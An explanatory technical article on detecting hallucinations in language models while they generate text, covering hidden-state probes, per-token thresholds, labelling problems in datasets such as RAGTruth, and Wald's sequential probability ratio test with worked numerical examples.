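# Detecting hallucinations early during generation with sequential tests on internal states

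## What a monitor can observe while a model is writing

Given a question, and often some documents to answer from, a large language model writes a reply by continuing the text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sometimes the reply reads smoothly but contains something false, such as a date that appears in none of the documents or a court case that never took place. Researchers call this *hallucination*, and many methods for detecting it examine the reply once the model has finished. By then, a user watching the words appear has already read the mistake. A monitor that works during generation could step in sooner by following signals from the model token by token and raising an alarm when they look like the start of an error. But a monitor quick enough to react to weak signs of error will also react to harmless ones, a trade-off that statisticians have studied since the 1940s,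 first for factory inspection.

A "false" statement can be wrong about the world or unfaithful to a source text supplied with the question. The source matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches documents and the model has to answer from them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) divides unfaithful content into content that contradicts the source and content that the source cannot verify. A true sentence can therefore count as a hallucination if nothing in the source supports it.

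### What each step leaves to read

To write token number $t$, the model takes in the prompt $x$ and every token written so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. This computation is called a *forward pass*. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, write the resulting next-token distribution as $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$. The system picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

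The crudest signal available to a monitor is the text itself. The monitor can detect that a name or number has just appeared, or send the latest sentence to a second model that checks it against the source. This works even when a commercial service returns only the model's text, but a sentence can't be checked until most of it has been written.

The next-token distribution shows how sure the model was. Its *entropy* is high when the model spread its probability over many candidates. The *log-probability* of a written token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This is about −0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and −4.6 for 0.01. A low value can mean that the model was guessing, or just that it was choosing between two synonyms.

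*Hidden states* lie deeper. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long, from which the next layer works. Only someone who runs the model can read these vectors, and nobody can read them by eye. That is the job of a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to pick out one property, such as "this token is hallucinated". Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use one of the simplest kinds:

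$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ on labeled tokens until the hallucinated ones tend to score high.

A probe takes almost no compute to run. The model already computes the hidden state to write the next token, so the probe adds only one weighted sum to the same forward pass and needs no second sample or search. The somewhat larger probe that Davidov and colleagues train has two layers and roughly $10^4$ parameters, while the models it monitors have 4 and 7 billion. The model computes a token's hidden states only when it takes that token as input to generate the next one, so a probe's score for a token arrives one step after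 the token's log-probability.

To raise an alarm while a model is writing, a monitor needs a *stopping rule*, which means its decision at token $t$ may depend only on what it has observed up to $t$. A detector can score every token or step without meeting this requirement. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) also read hidden states, averaging them over each step of a chain of reasoning. But their deployable detector is a bidirectional network, so its score for an early step depends on later steps too. It can locate the first error in a finished solution but cannot raise an alarm halfway through.

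### One invented date

Suppose a source text names Ellen Marsh as the designer of the two-lane Harrow Bridge but gives no opening date. The model writes: "Ellen Marsh designed the Harrow Bridge, which opened on 14 June 1925 and carries two lanes of traffic." This sentence has 20 tokens if each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one.

The model made up the date, which fills tokens 11 to 13. These consecutive tokens are the *span*, and the first, "14", is the *onset*. An alarm at "1925" has a *detection delay* of 2 tokens. An alarm at "Marsh" is a false alarm because the model has written nothing unsupported yet. If the monitor raises no alarm by the end of the sentence, it has missed the hallucination, which lowers its *recall*, the share of real hallucinations it detects.

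The average delay depends on how misses are counted, so *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports it in two ways. The first average covers only the hallucinations that the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only the easy cases can look very fast. The second also includes misses and alarms raised before the onset. It counts each of these as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response after the onset, which would be 9 in the bridge sentence.

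Most studies report neither. They report *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated token scores above a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take two imaginary detectors and their scores on the bridge sentence:

| Token | Hallucinated? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marsh" | no | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "14" (onset) | yes | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| "June" | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
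| "1925" | yes | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| the other 16 tokens | no | below 0.40 | below 0.40 |

Both detectors score the hallucinated token higher in 49 of the 3 × 17 = 51 possible pairs of a hallucinated and a faithful token, so both have an AUROC of 0.96. The alarm threshold must be above 0.80 to avoid an alarm at "Marsh", an unusual surname. Detector B then raises an alarm at the onset of the hallucination, while detector A does so at "1925", when the whole date is already on the screen. Lowering A's threshold to 0.40 would catch the "14", but A would already have raised an alarm at token 2. AUROC ignores the order of the tokens, so it cannot distinguish the two detectors.

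False alarms are harder to control in longer responses. The responses in Itkin's data run to about 120 tokens, and each token is another opportunity for a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, with independent errors, about 70% of clean responses would set off at least one. Keeping the rate to 1% per response requires a per-token rate near 1 in 10,000, and a threshold that strict misses many real onsets. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it is a poor guide to performance at one this strict. One of Itkin's detectors, which used text features and log-probabilities, had a token AUROC of 0.785 but caught only 34% of the hallucinated responses. Its mean delay was about 55 tokens, with misses counted. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) reports a median hallucinated span of six to eight tokens in the same corpus, depending on the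 model.

### Three kinds of label

An onset exists only relative to somebody's labels, and studies label different things.

Some studies label hallucinated tokens or spans. Human annotation is slow, so several groups use models instead. Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in each response; its labels matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 cases. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) took its reference labels for solutions to mathematical problems from two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3. Where a span begins is partly a matter of convention. Obeso and colleagues point out that in "born in 2002", only the final token may be wrong, while the label covers the whole phrase. A monitor that fires as soon as the wrong token appears is then scored as several tokens late.

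Work on mathematics more often labels reasoning steps. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the earliest wrong step in model-written solutions. They kept a solution only if three experts agreed, which removed about 30% of the material and left 3,400 cases. They asked for the earliest error because the correctness of later steps becomes unclear. For example, if one step finds $x = 2$ instead of $x = 3$, the algebra that follows may be valid but rest on a wrong value. Alvarez and Baheri resolve this ambiguity by counting every step after the first error as wrong.

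The easiest label to obtain is whether the final answer is right, which a program can often check. This label applies to the whole response, so it doesn't mark where an error begins. Davidov and colleagues prefer it for deciding whether to withhold an answer, because a model can reach a correct intermediate result and then change it to a wrong one, or the reverse.

Step labels and answer labels can disagree. Zheng and colleagues examined solutions with correct final answers and found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (the GSM8K set), 18.8% of those to the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to two sets of olympiad-level problems. An alarm at such a step counts as correct under step labels but as a false alarm under answer labels, so false-alarm rates measured with the two kinds of label are not comparable. The solutions came from open models from 2024 or earlier,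 and newer models may make these errors at different rates, but the two kinds of label would still classify such alarms differently.

### RAGTruth

Itkin's delays and Snel and Oh's span lengths both come from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 inputs. The models had to answer everyday questions from retrieved passages, describe a business from structured data, or summarise news. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. The two annotators' agreement was 91.8% at the response level and 78.8% at the span level, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a delay on this corpus.

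The test split holds 450 of the inputs and their 2,700 responses. Itkin counts hallucinations in 943 of these responses, covering about 4% of the roughly 341,000 tokens. Under the strict labelling standard, a response that says a restaurant takes credit cards when the input doesn't mention this contains a hallucination, even if the claim is true, though Niu and colleagues flag such possibly true spans separately. They also found that hallucinations in answers and summaries tend to come towards the end, where a slow monitor has few tokens left in which to react.

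RAGTruth is deservedly popular because models made its errors without being told to. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on HaluEval, a benchmark built by telling a model to hallucinate, and it reached an F1 score of 99.6%. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are right.) The same approach scored 66–69% on RAGTruth and on their own corpus of natural errors.

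It has two weaknesses, though. Its six models date from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2), and its annotators missed many hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a second annotation of 408 responses that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Its own, broader re-annotation found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels. The two figures need not agree, because the first counts spans and the second counts cases. When a monitor fires on a real but unmarked hallucination, it is scored as a false alarm. False-alarm rates on the original labels are therefore probably too high, and some recorded onsets come later than the first real error.

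### How much evidence one token carries

Suppose a monitor sees a single fact about each token: whether the model was unsure of it, meaning that its log-probability fell below some cut-off. Say this happens for 60% of hallucinated tokens and 20% of faithful ones. An unsure token is then three times as probable under "hallucinated" as under "faithful", and a sure token half as probable (40% against 80%). The logarithm of that ratio is the *log-likelihood ratio*:

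$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx +1.10 \ \text{(unsure)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx -0.69 \ \text{(sure)}$$

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a monitor can keep a running total. The sequence unsure, sure, unsure gives 1.10 − 0.69 + 1.10 ≈ 1.50, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of hallucination. If only 4% of tokens are hallucinated overall, and these three are either all hallucinated or all not, this evidence raises the probability of hallucination to only about 16%.

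The average log-likelihood ratio over hallucinated tokens is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the faithful distribution:

$$D = 0.6 \times 1.10 + 0.4 \times (-0.69) \approx 0.38$$

The unit is the *nat*, after the natural logarithm. Over faithful tokens the same average is about −0.33, so a running total tends to fall before the onset and rise after it. The divergence is the average rise per token after the onset. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. At 0.38 nats per token, that is about 12 hallucinated tokens, four times the length of the bridge's invented date. At 2.3 nats per token, it would be two tokens. This calculation assumes that each token adds new evidence, but neighbouring tokens tend to carry overlapping evidence, so a real monitor usually gains less from each one.

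Four main approaches turn such readings into an alarm. The simplest is to build the best possible score for each token and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Sequential testing assesses the response as a whole, and after each token it updates the evidence that the response will turn out wrong. Change-point detection treats the onset of a hallucination as the moment when the signals switch from one distribution to another. It detects the switch with rules such as CUSUM, a running total of log-likelihood ratios that resets to zero whenever it would go negative. Optimal stopping, the approach of Davidov and colleagues, assigns a value to giving up and halts the model once the expected reward of continuing falls below it.

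## Scoring each token and raising an alarm at a threshold

A monitor that compares each token's score with a fixed threshold keeps no record of earlier scores. The argument for this design is that the model's attention mechanism already carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the hidden state of token 200 can reflect all 199 tokens before it. If a classifier can tell from that state that the current token is false, keeping a running total of scores adds little. An alarm at the onset of a hallucination has zero delay, and another stopping rule could only raise it earlier by guessing. On this view, researchers should focus on improving labels and classifiers.

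Benchmarks with token-level labels date from 2022. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier, SAPLMA, to predict from hidden states whether a statement was false, and many later probes use the same approach.

### A probe for invented names and dates

Obeso and colleagues built the best-documented monitor of this kind. To get long answers full of checkable details, some of them invented, they combined LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, with LongFact++, a new set ten times as large. Most LongFact++ questions are about narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. Others ask for biographies, research summaries with citations, or the background to landmark American court cases. Every prompt also asks for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so the answers probably contain more invented details than ordinary answers.

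The labelling model, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and marked each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two both count as hallucinated, so a true but obscure citation can be mislabelled. The model's labels agreed with a human annotator's 84% of the time. Obeso and colleagues also tested it on 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages in which they had planted 904 errors. It found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged.

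That second figure makes the detection scores much harder to interpret. Suppose a fifth of the entities in real answers are invented. A labeller that flags all of these and 15.8% of the true ones marks about 33 entities in every 100 as hallucinated, and 13 of those 33 are true. A perfect detector scored against these labels would appear to miss 39% of hallucinations. A probe that learns the labeller's mistakes can even score higher than the perfect detector.

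The probe's score $p_i$ for each token is the weighted sum from the previous section, computed at a layer 95% of the way up the stack. The interesting part is the training. In a span like "born in 2002", where only the final "02" may be wrong, ordinary training would push the probe to score "born" and "in" highly as well, although both are harmless. So Obeso and colleagues combine two penalties:

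$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The left-hand sum runs over all tokens $i$, with a weight $w_i$ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The right-hand sum runs over entities $s$ and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

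Suppose the probe scores the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" in a hallucinated entity at 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token-by-token penalty is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.20 + 0.11 = 5.91, nearly all from the first three tokens, which contain no error. The *span-max* penalty is 0.11. For a correct entity, the span-max penalty is small only if every token scores low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

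A variant trains the probe together with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the model. This improves detection but also changes what the model writes. Without a constraint on the adapters, a judge model preferred the altered Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. A penalty for departing from the original next-token distribution raised this to 53% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890, so adapters can improve detection without much loss of answer quality.

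### What the scores mean at a fixed false-alarm rate

Obeso and colleagues used *semantic entropy* as a baseline. This method samples ten continuations from the point where an entity begins, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. It takes far more compute than a probe. The table shows AUROC, then recall at a 10% false-positive rate, for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
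|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 / 39% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
| HealthBench (medical, not in training) | 0.60 / 26% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
| MATH (not in training) | 0.79 / 40% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

The probes perform best in every comparison and still work well on medical questions they never saw in training. Hallucinations are clearly easier to detect in short trivia answers, but linear probes trained only on short answers transfer poorly to long ones, where they trailed by about 0.10 AUROC. On MATH, the adapters raise AUROC but lower recall.

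On the long-answer sets, the 10% false-alarm rate is per correct entity. An answer with 20 correct names and dates would draw two false alarms on average, and if errors were independent, about 88% of such answers would draw at least one. Limiting false alarms to 10% of these answers would require a rate near 0.5% per entity, far stricter than the setting in the table.

The long-answer scores cover only the entities that the labeller picked out, so an alarm on an ordinary word between them does not affect the probe's result, even though a live monitor scores those words too. The loss also excludes them by the end of training, when $\omega$ reaches 1. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production use, based partly on a trial in which the system withheld its answer when the score was high.

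### Detectors from 2026

Detecting false claims about the world is a different task for a probe from detecting claims missing from a source. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) tested a version of the Obeso probe on the question-answering portion of RAGTruth and measured a token-level AUROC of 0.70. Their own detector, which was not trained on RAGTruth, reached 0.90.

They achieved this by training the model and the detector together, which shifted the hidden states so that unsupported tokens were easier to separate. The training questions concern facts from Wikipedia dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the models to have learned, and about half the prompts leave out the passage with the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, marked the unsupported tokens. One person checked 100 responses and found good agreement on whether each contained a hallucination (an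 F1 score of 95.4%), but didn't check where the marked spans begin.

Ridder and colleagues' detector reads one hidden state at a time and adds 3.7 million parameters, so it can run during generation. Its advantage over the Obeso probe depends on the benchmark, and on a third one, HDM-Bench, it scored 0.77 against the probe's 0.76. The joint training also reduced the share of Llama 2 7B's responses with hallucinations from 57% to 13%. For the newer Qwen3-4B, which had less room to improve, the share fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

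*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on the same portion of RAGTruth, this time with a detector trained on the dataset's human labels. An open model reads the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without, and the detector measures how far each token's hidden state shifts between the two readings. The shift should be large for a token that comes from the documents. A token can also depend on the documents indirectly, by continuing from an earlier sentence that drew on them, so another feature subtracts the shift that the token inherits from the preceding answer. A final smoothing step assumes that neighbouring tokens usually share a label.

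With Qwen3-8B as the reader, this gives an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.882 for SAPLMA. *Average precision*, roughly the share of alarms that are right averaged over all levels of recall, is 0.594 against 0.418. Random guessing would score about the share of hallucinated tokens, a few per cent. But the smoothing uses scores from later tokens, which a live monitor doesn't have. Without smoothing, AUROC drops to 0.916 and average precision to 0.534, which are fairer figures for early detection. A live version would still have to run the model a second time without the documents.

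Seeing later text also helps a detector that uses no hidden states from the model it checks. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, computes 33 features for each word, including whether it occurs in the source, whether a separate model labels its sentence as contradicted by the source, and how improbable it is under a small language model. Scoring each word separately with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, yields an AUROC of 0.730 on all of RAGTruth. A recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions yields 0.840, but it also has to wait for the text after a word before scoring it.

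In mathematics, labels are hard to obtain because no web search can confirm a step in a proof. Min and colleagues had four language models mark the wrong passages in each training solution, and weighted their votes by how well each agreed with the stronger models that supplied the reference labels. They then trained separate detectors of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to check finished solutions. On flawed solutions to the MATH-500 problems, the smallest detector reached a token-level F1 of 64%, compared with 55% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size. The largest detector scored only slightly higher (65%), but it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of tokens in correct solutions, compared with 5.2% for the smallest. This reduction matters more for a monitor that must avoid false alarms throughout long correct solutions, and the F1 score on flawed solutions does not reflect it.

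### Which tokens to read

Many detectors never score every token. They aim at one verdict per answer, and where they read decides how early that verdict can come. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, list five rules:

- pool the features of all tokens;
- read the first token;
- read the last token;
- test every token and flag the answer if any one fails;
- test short sliding windows in the same way.

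Pooling and last-token reading have to wait for the end. Testing every token is the threshold monitor itself.

Detectors often read internal states at fixed positions because this is simple. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) covers two such positions, one just before the answer starts and the other at the answer's second-to-last token. A score before the answer starts gives the earliest possible warning, but it can show only that the question is risky, not which claim will be false. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the last token of the first sentence. The best place to read is the exact answer, such as a requested name, but finding it normally requires knowing the right answer. Models tend to state their answer early, so the end of the first sentence is a simple substitute. An alarm there comes after the short answer but before the explanation.

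Other methods learn which tokens to focus on. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, train a detector using only a right-or-wrong label for each whole answer. The detector scores every token and averages roughly the top tenth of the scores, which is six tokens in a 50-token answer. Training raises these top scores in wrong answers and lowers them in right ones. This suits a threshold monitor well, because the highest-scoring tokens in correct answers are the ones that cause false alarms. The averaged verdict still requires the whole answer, since later tokens can change which ones are in the top tenth.

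In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) go further by giving the classifier hidden states from all 32 layers for up to 96 answer tokens at once. They note that hidden states exist before the next token appears, which should allow a warning during generation, but they don't claim to have solved early detection.

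*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses two probes. The first predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and the second predicts whether the extracted entity is hallucinated. A complete name should be easier to assess than its first syllable, but the second probe can't run until the end of the entity is detected. For the invented bridge date, "14 June 1925", the end is detected only at the following "and", a delay of three tokens.

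### How late the alarm comes

Obeso and colleagues give each entity the score of its highest-scoring token, which is the main objection to using their results as evidence of *early* detection. Detectors A and B from the bridge example would get the same score for the invented date, because both peak at 0.95 within it, even though B raises its alarm two tokens sooner. The span-max loss also ignores when the peak occurs, so a probe that scores high only on the last token of every invented entity satisfies it completely.

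The delay may not matter, because entities are short. In the long answers of Llama 3.1 8B, the median entity has 5 tokens and 90% have 13 or fewer. If the probe catches a five-token name at all, the alarm comes at most four tokens after the name begins, which is about the time a reader takes to read it. Snel and Oh found that the first token of a span is the easiest to detect, which would shorten the delay further.

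For names and dates this reply seems right, but it bounds the delay only for the entities that the probe catches. At the setting in the table, the best probe misses 28% of the entities it should catch in LongFact. The reply is weaker for errors in how real things are related. The labeller marked phrases such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" as a whole, because every name in them may be real. The reply fails for the MATH results, where a solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so a probe that reacted only at the final line would do just as well as one that caught the first wrong step.

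Spans are often longer outside the entity setting. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, used three labelled datasets, and their token counts imply a mean span of about 12 tokens in two of them and 27 in the third. They also tested onset detection directly by training classifiers to tag the first token of a span differently from the rest.

Their simplest classifier uses one token's hidden states at a time, so it could run live. On answers from SmolLM2, a small open model, its AUROC for onset tokens was 0.90, as good as the headline figures above. But it correctly tagged only 39% of the 265 onsets (recall), and 32% of its onset tags were correct (precision). A more elaborate network raised precision to 54%, but its recall fell to 23%, and it also uses later tokens. On RAGTruth answers from Mistral 7B, the simple classifier had 26% recall and 19% precision,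 but the test set had just 57 onsets, so those figures are rough.

This test penalizes slightly late alarms more than a user would. If the classifier tags the second token of an invented name as the onset, the test counts two errors, a missed onset and a wrong tag, while a reader would see an alarm one token late. The low precision therefore reflects slightly late alarms as well as false ones. The classifier can also catch a hallucination after its onset. On SmolLM2's answers, it correctly tagged 49% of the tokens after the onset. If detections at each token were independent, it would catch about 84% of hallucinations by their third token. Neighbouring tokens share most of their evidence, so the real figure is probably lower.

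## Testing whether the whole response will be wrong

A response can be wrong even when no single token stands out as a likely error. The solution to an algebra problem may contain a dozen steps that each show slight uncertainty, none of which would cross a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare. A monitor that adds up the uncertainty across steps might still detect that the solution is wrong. The second approach therefore tests the response as a whole. It assumes that a response will end in either a right or a wrong answer, and that the two kinds of response produce different signals from the first token onwards. The monitor must classify the response from as few tokens as possible.

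### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard procedure, the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), in the 1940s. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a reading $x$ in a response that will turn out right, and $q(x)$ its probability in one that will turn out wrong. If the readings are independent, the evidence after $n$ tokens is the sum of their log-likelihood ratios:

$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{q(x_t)}{p(x_t)}$$

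The monitor keeps reading while this total lies between a lower boundary, $\ln A$, and an upper boundary, $\ln B$. It raises an alarm if the total reaches the upper boundary, or clears the response and stops reading if the total reaches the lower boundary.

The boundaries follow from the error rates that the user will accept. Call the false-alarm rate per response $\alpha$ and the share of wrong responses that the test clears $\beta$. Now consider every sequence of readings that ends in an alarm. At the moment of the alarm the likelihood ratio is at least $B$, so each of these sequences is at least $B$ times as probable in a wrong response as in a right one. Summed over all such sequences, the probability is $1-\beta$ for wrong responses and $\alpha$ for right ones. Hence $1-\beta \ge B\alpha$, and the same argument at the lower boundary gives $\beta \le A(1-\alpha)$. Treating both as equalities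 sets the boundaries:

$$B = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad A = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give this proof and explain that the equalities are only approximate because the total usually jumps a little past the boundary instead of landing on it. This overshoot requires some extra reading but does little harm to the error rates, which can never exceed $1/B$ and $A$.

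With a target false-alarm rate of 5% and a target miss rate of 10%, $B$ is 18 and $A$ is about 0.105, so the boundaries on the logarithmic scale are 2.89 and −2.25. The true error rates can be at most 5.6% and 10.5%. In the earlier signal, an "unsure" token adds 1.10 to the total and a "sure" one subtracts 0.69. If the response starts with three unsure tokens, the total reaches 3.30 and sets off the alarm. If it starts with four sure tokens instead, the total falls to −2.77 and the test clears the response.

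Wald also showed that the average total when the test stops equals the average number of tokens read times the average evidence per token. For a wrong response, the total ends near 2.89 in 90% of cases, raising an alarm, and near −2.25 in the rest, so it averages 2.38. At 0.5 nats per token, the test therefore decides after about five tokens on average. At the 0.38 nats per token of the sure-or-unsure signal, it would take a little over six, plus slightly more for overshoot.

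An exercise in the notes shows how many observations early stopping can save. Each observation either doubles or halves the likelihood ratio, and doubling has a probability of 2/3 under one hypothesis and 1/3 under the other. A fixed-length test needs 23 observations to keep both error rates below 5%. An SPRT with boundaries at 32 and 1/32 needs 14 on average, and its error rates are only 3%. It needs fewer because it stops early on easy cases, where a fixed-length test continues long after the answer is clear.

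Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among all tests with error rates no higher than those of a given SPRT, the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. So none of these tests can detect wrong responses faster on average than the SPRT, even by taking longer over right ones.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution, $p$ or $q$. Tokens violate these assumptions badly. If every second token's reading repeated the one before it, the monitor would count all its evidence twice. A total of 2.89 would then represent only 1.45 nats of real evidence, a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of 18 to 1, and the ceiling on the false-alarm rate would rise from 5.6% to 24%. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026)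 argues more generally that deployed language models behave as dependent processes, and that statistical guarantees for them must hold under that dependence.

The proof of the boundaries does not assume independence. It needs only the correct likelihood ratio for the whole sequence, with the probability of each reading conditioned on the readings before it. Adding up separate ratios for each token does require independence, as do the formula for the reading time and the optimality theorem. So a monitor can keep Wald's error control on real text if it can estimate how probable an entire sequence of readings is, but that is much harder than training a probe on single tokens.

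### Adding up ten tokens

Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, took the easier route and assumed independence. They worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their method, Multi-Token Reliability Estimation (MTRE), reads the *logits* at each token, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. There are about 32,000 of them, one for each entry in the vocabulary. A trained network turns the logits at token $t$ into a probability $p_t$ that the response is truthful, and MTRE sums the log-odds over at most ten tokens:

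$$\Lambda = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The sign convention is the reverse of the one above, so a negative total means "hallucinated". If the first three tokens score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the terms are 0.41, −0.41 and −1.39. They add up to −1.39, so the test flags the answer. A probe that read only the first token would have passed it.

First-token probes were the baseline to improve on, because earlier work had found that the first token's logits alone carry a lot of information about whether an answer is reliable. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the logits of good and bad answers at each position. The divergence tends to peak early when the model answers a benchmark question directly, but it tends to peak much later when the model has to judge whether its own earlier answer was correct. A first-token probe misses this later peak because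 it only reads the first position.

The tests covered four open models, most with 7 billion parameters. MAD-Bench contains misleading questions, such as what the three cats are doing in a picture of two cats. MM-SafetyBench contains harmful requests, and MathVista contains math problems with figures. Four more tasks involve counting simple shapes or line crossings. The second baseline, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models. The first two rows use the open-ended version of each question.

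| Task | First-token probe | P(True) | MTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting harmful requests (MM-SafetyBench) | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Spotting misleading questions (MAD-Bench) | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answers, MathVista | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Wrong self-checks, MathVista | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Wrong counts, line crossings | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Wrong counts, overlapping circles | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
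| Wrong counts, nested squares | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The main result is an average AUROC gain of 9.4 points (on a scale of 100) over the first-token probe and 12.1 points over P(True). The gain over the first-token probe ranges from zero to 39 points on nested squares, where the first token is nearly useless. The average gain over P(True) is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, in which P(True) scores more than 15 points lower in most comparisons.

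Even MTRE's gain over the first-token probe may come partly from its stronger classifier and not from the nine extra tokens. The probe is linear, while MTRE's network has three attention layers, at least on the counting tasks. A fair test would give the same network only the first token, but that comparison is missing.

MTRE never stops early, although Zollicoffer and colleagues describe it as a sequential test. It computes Wald's statistic over ten tokens, or over the whole answer if that is shorter, and then compares the total with zero. Because it doesn't use Wald's stopping boundaries, it saves no reading time and users can't choose a false-alarm rate. Zollicoffer and colleagues leave early stopping and other thresholds to future work.

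Zero is the right threshold only if truthful and hallucinated answers are equally common in the training data. Suppose 80% of the training answers are truthful. A token that carries no information then gets a score of 0.8, which adds 1.39 to the total, so ten such tokens add 13.9 in favour of "truthful". This happens because the base rate is included at every token when it should be included only once. Dividing it out at each step would fix this.

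An earlier method does stop early, but its observations are documents instead of tokens. *Hallucination Detection for Generative Large Language Models by Bayesian Sequential Estimation* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) splits a finished sentence into simple claims and searches the web for evidence on each, one document at a time. After each document, it updates the probability that the claim is true and weighs the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for another search. In one setting, the penalty is 14 for a miss, 24 for a false alarm and 1 for a search. If the claim is 95% likely to be true, accepting it has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. This is less than the penalty for another search, so the test stops.

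This setting used 3.05 documents on average for sentences written by GPT-3. Its scores for whole passages correlated with human judgments at 0.71. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with 20 further samples from the model, reached 0.65 with its best single measure, though it was slightly better at picking out false sentences. The test by Wang, Yan and colleagues saves search time after a sentence is written, so it doesn't flag a false sentence before it is finished.

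### Evidence that a monitor may check at every step

Wald's lower boundary is awkward for a monitor because a test that clears a response after four tokens doesn't check the later ones. More recent statistical methods drop this boundary and measure only how much evidence has built up against the hypothesis that the response is right.

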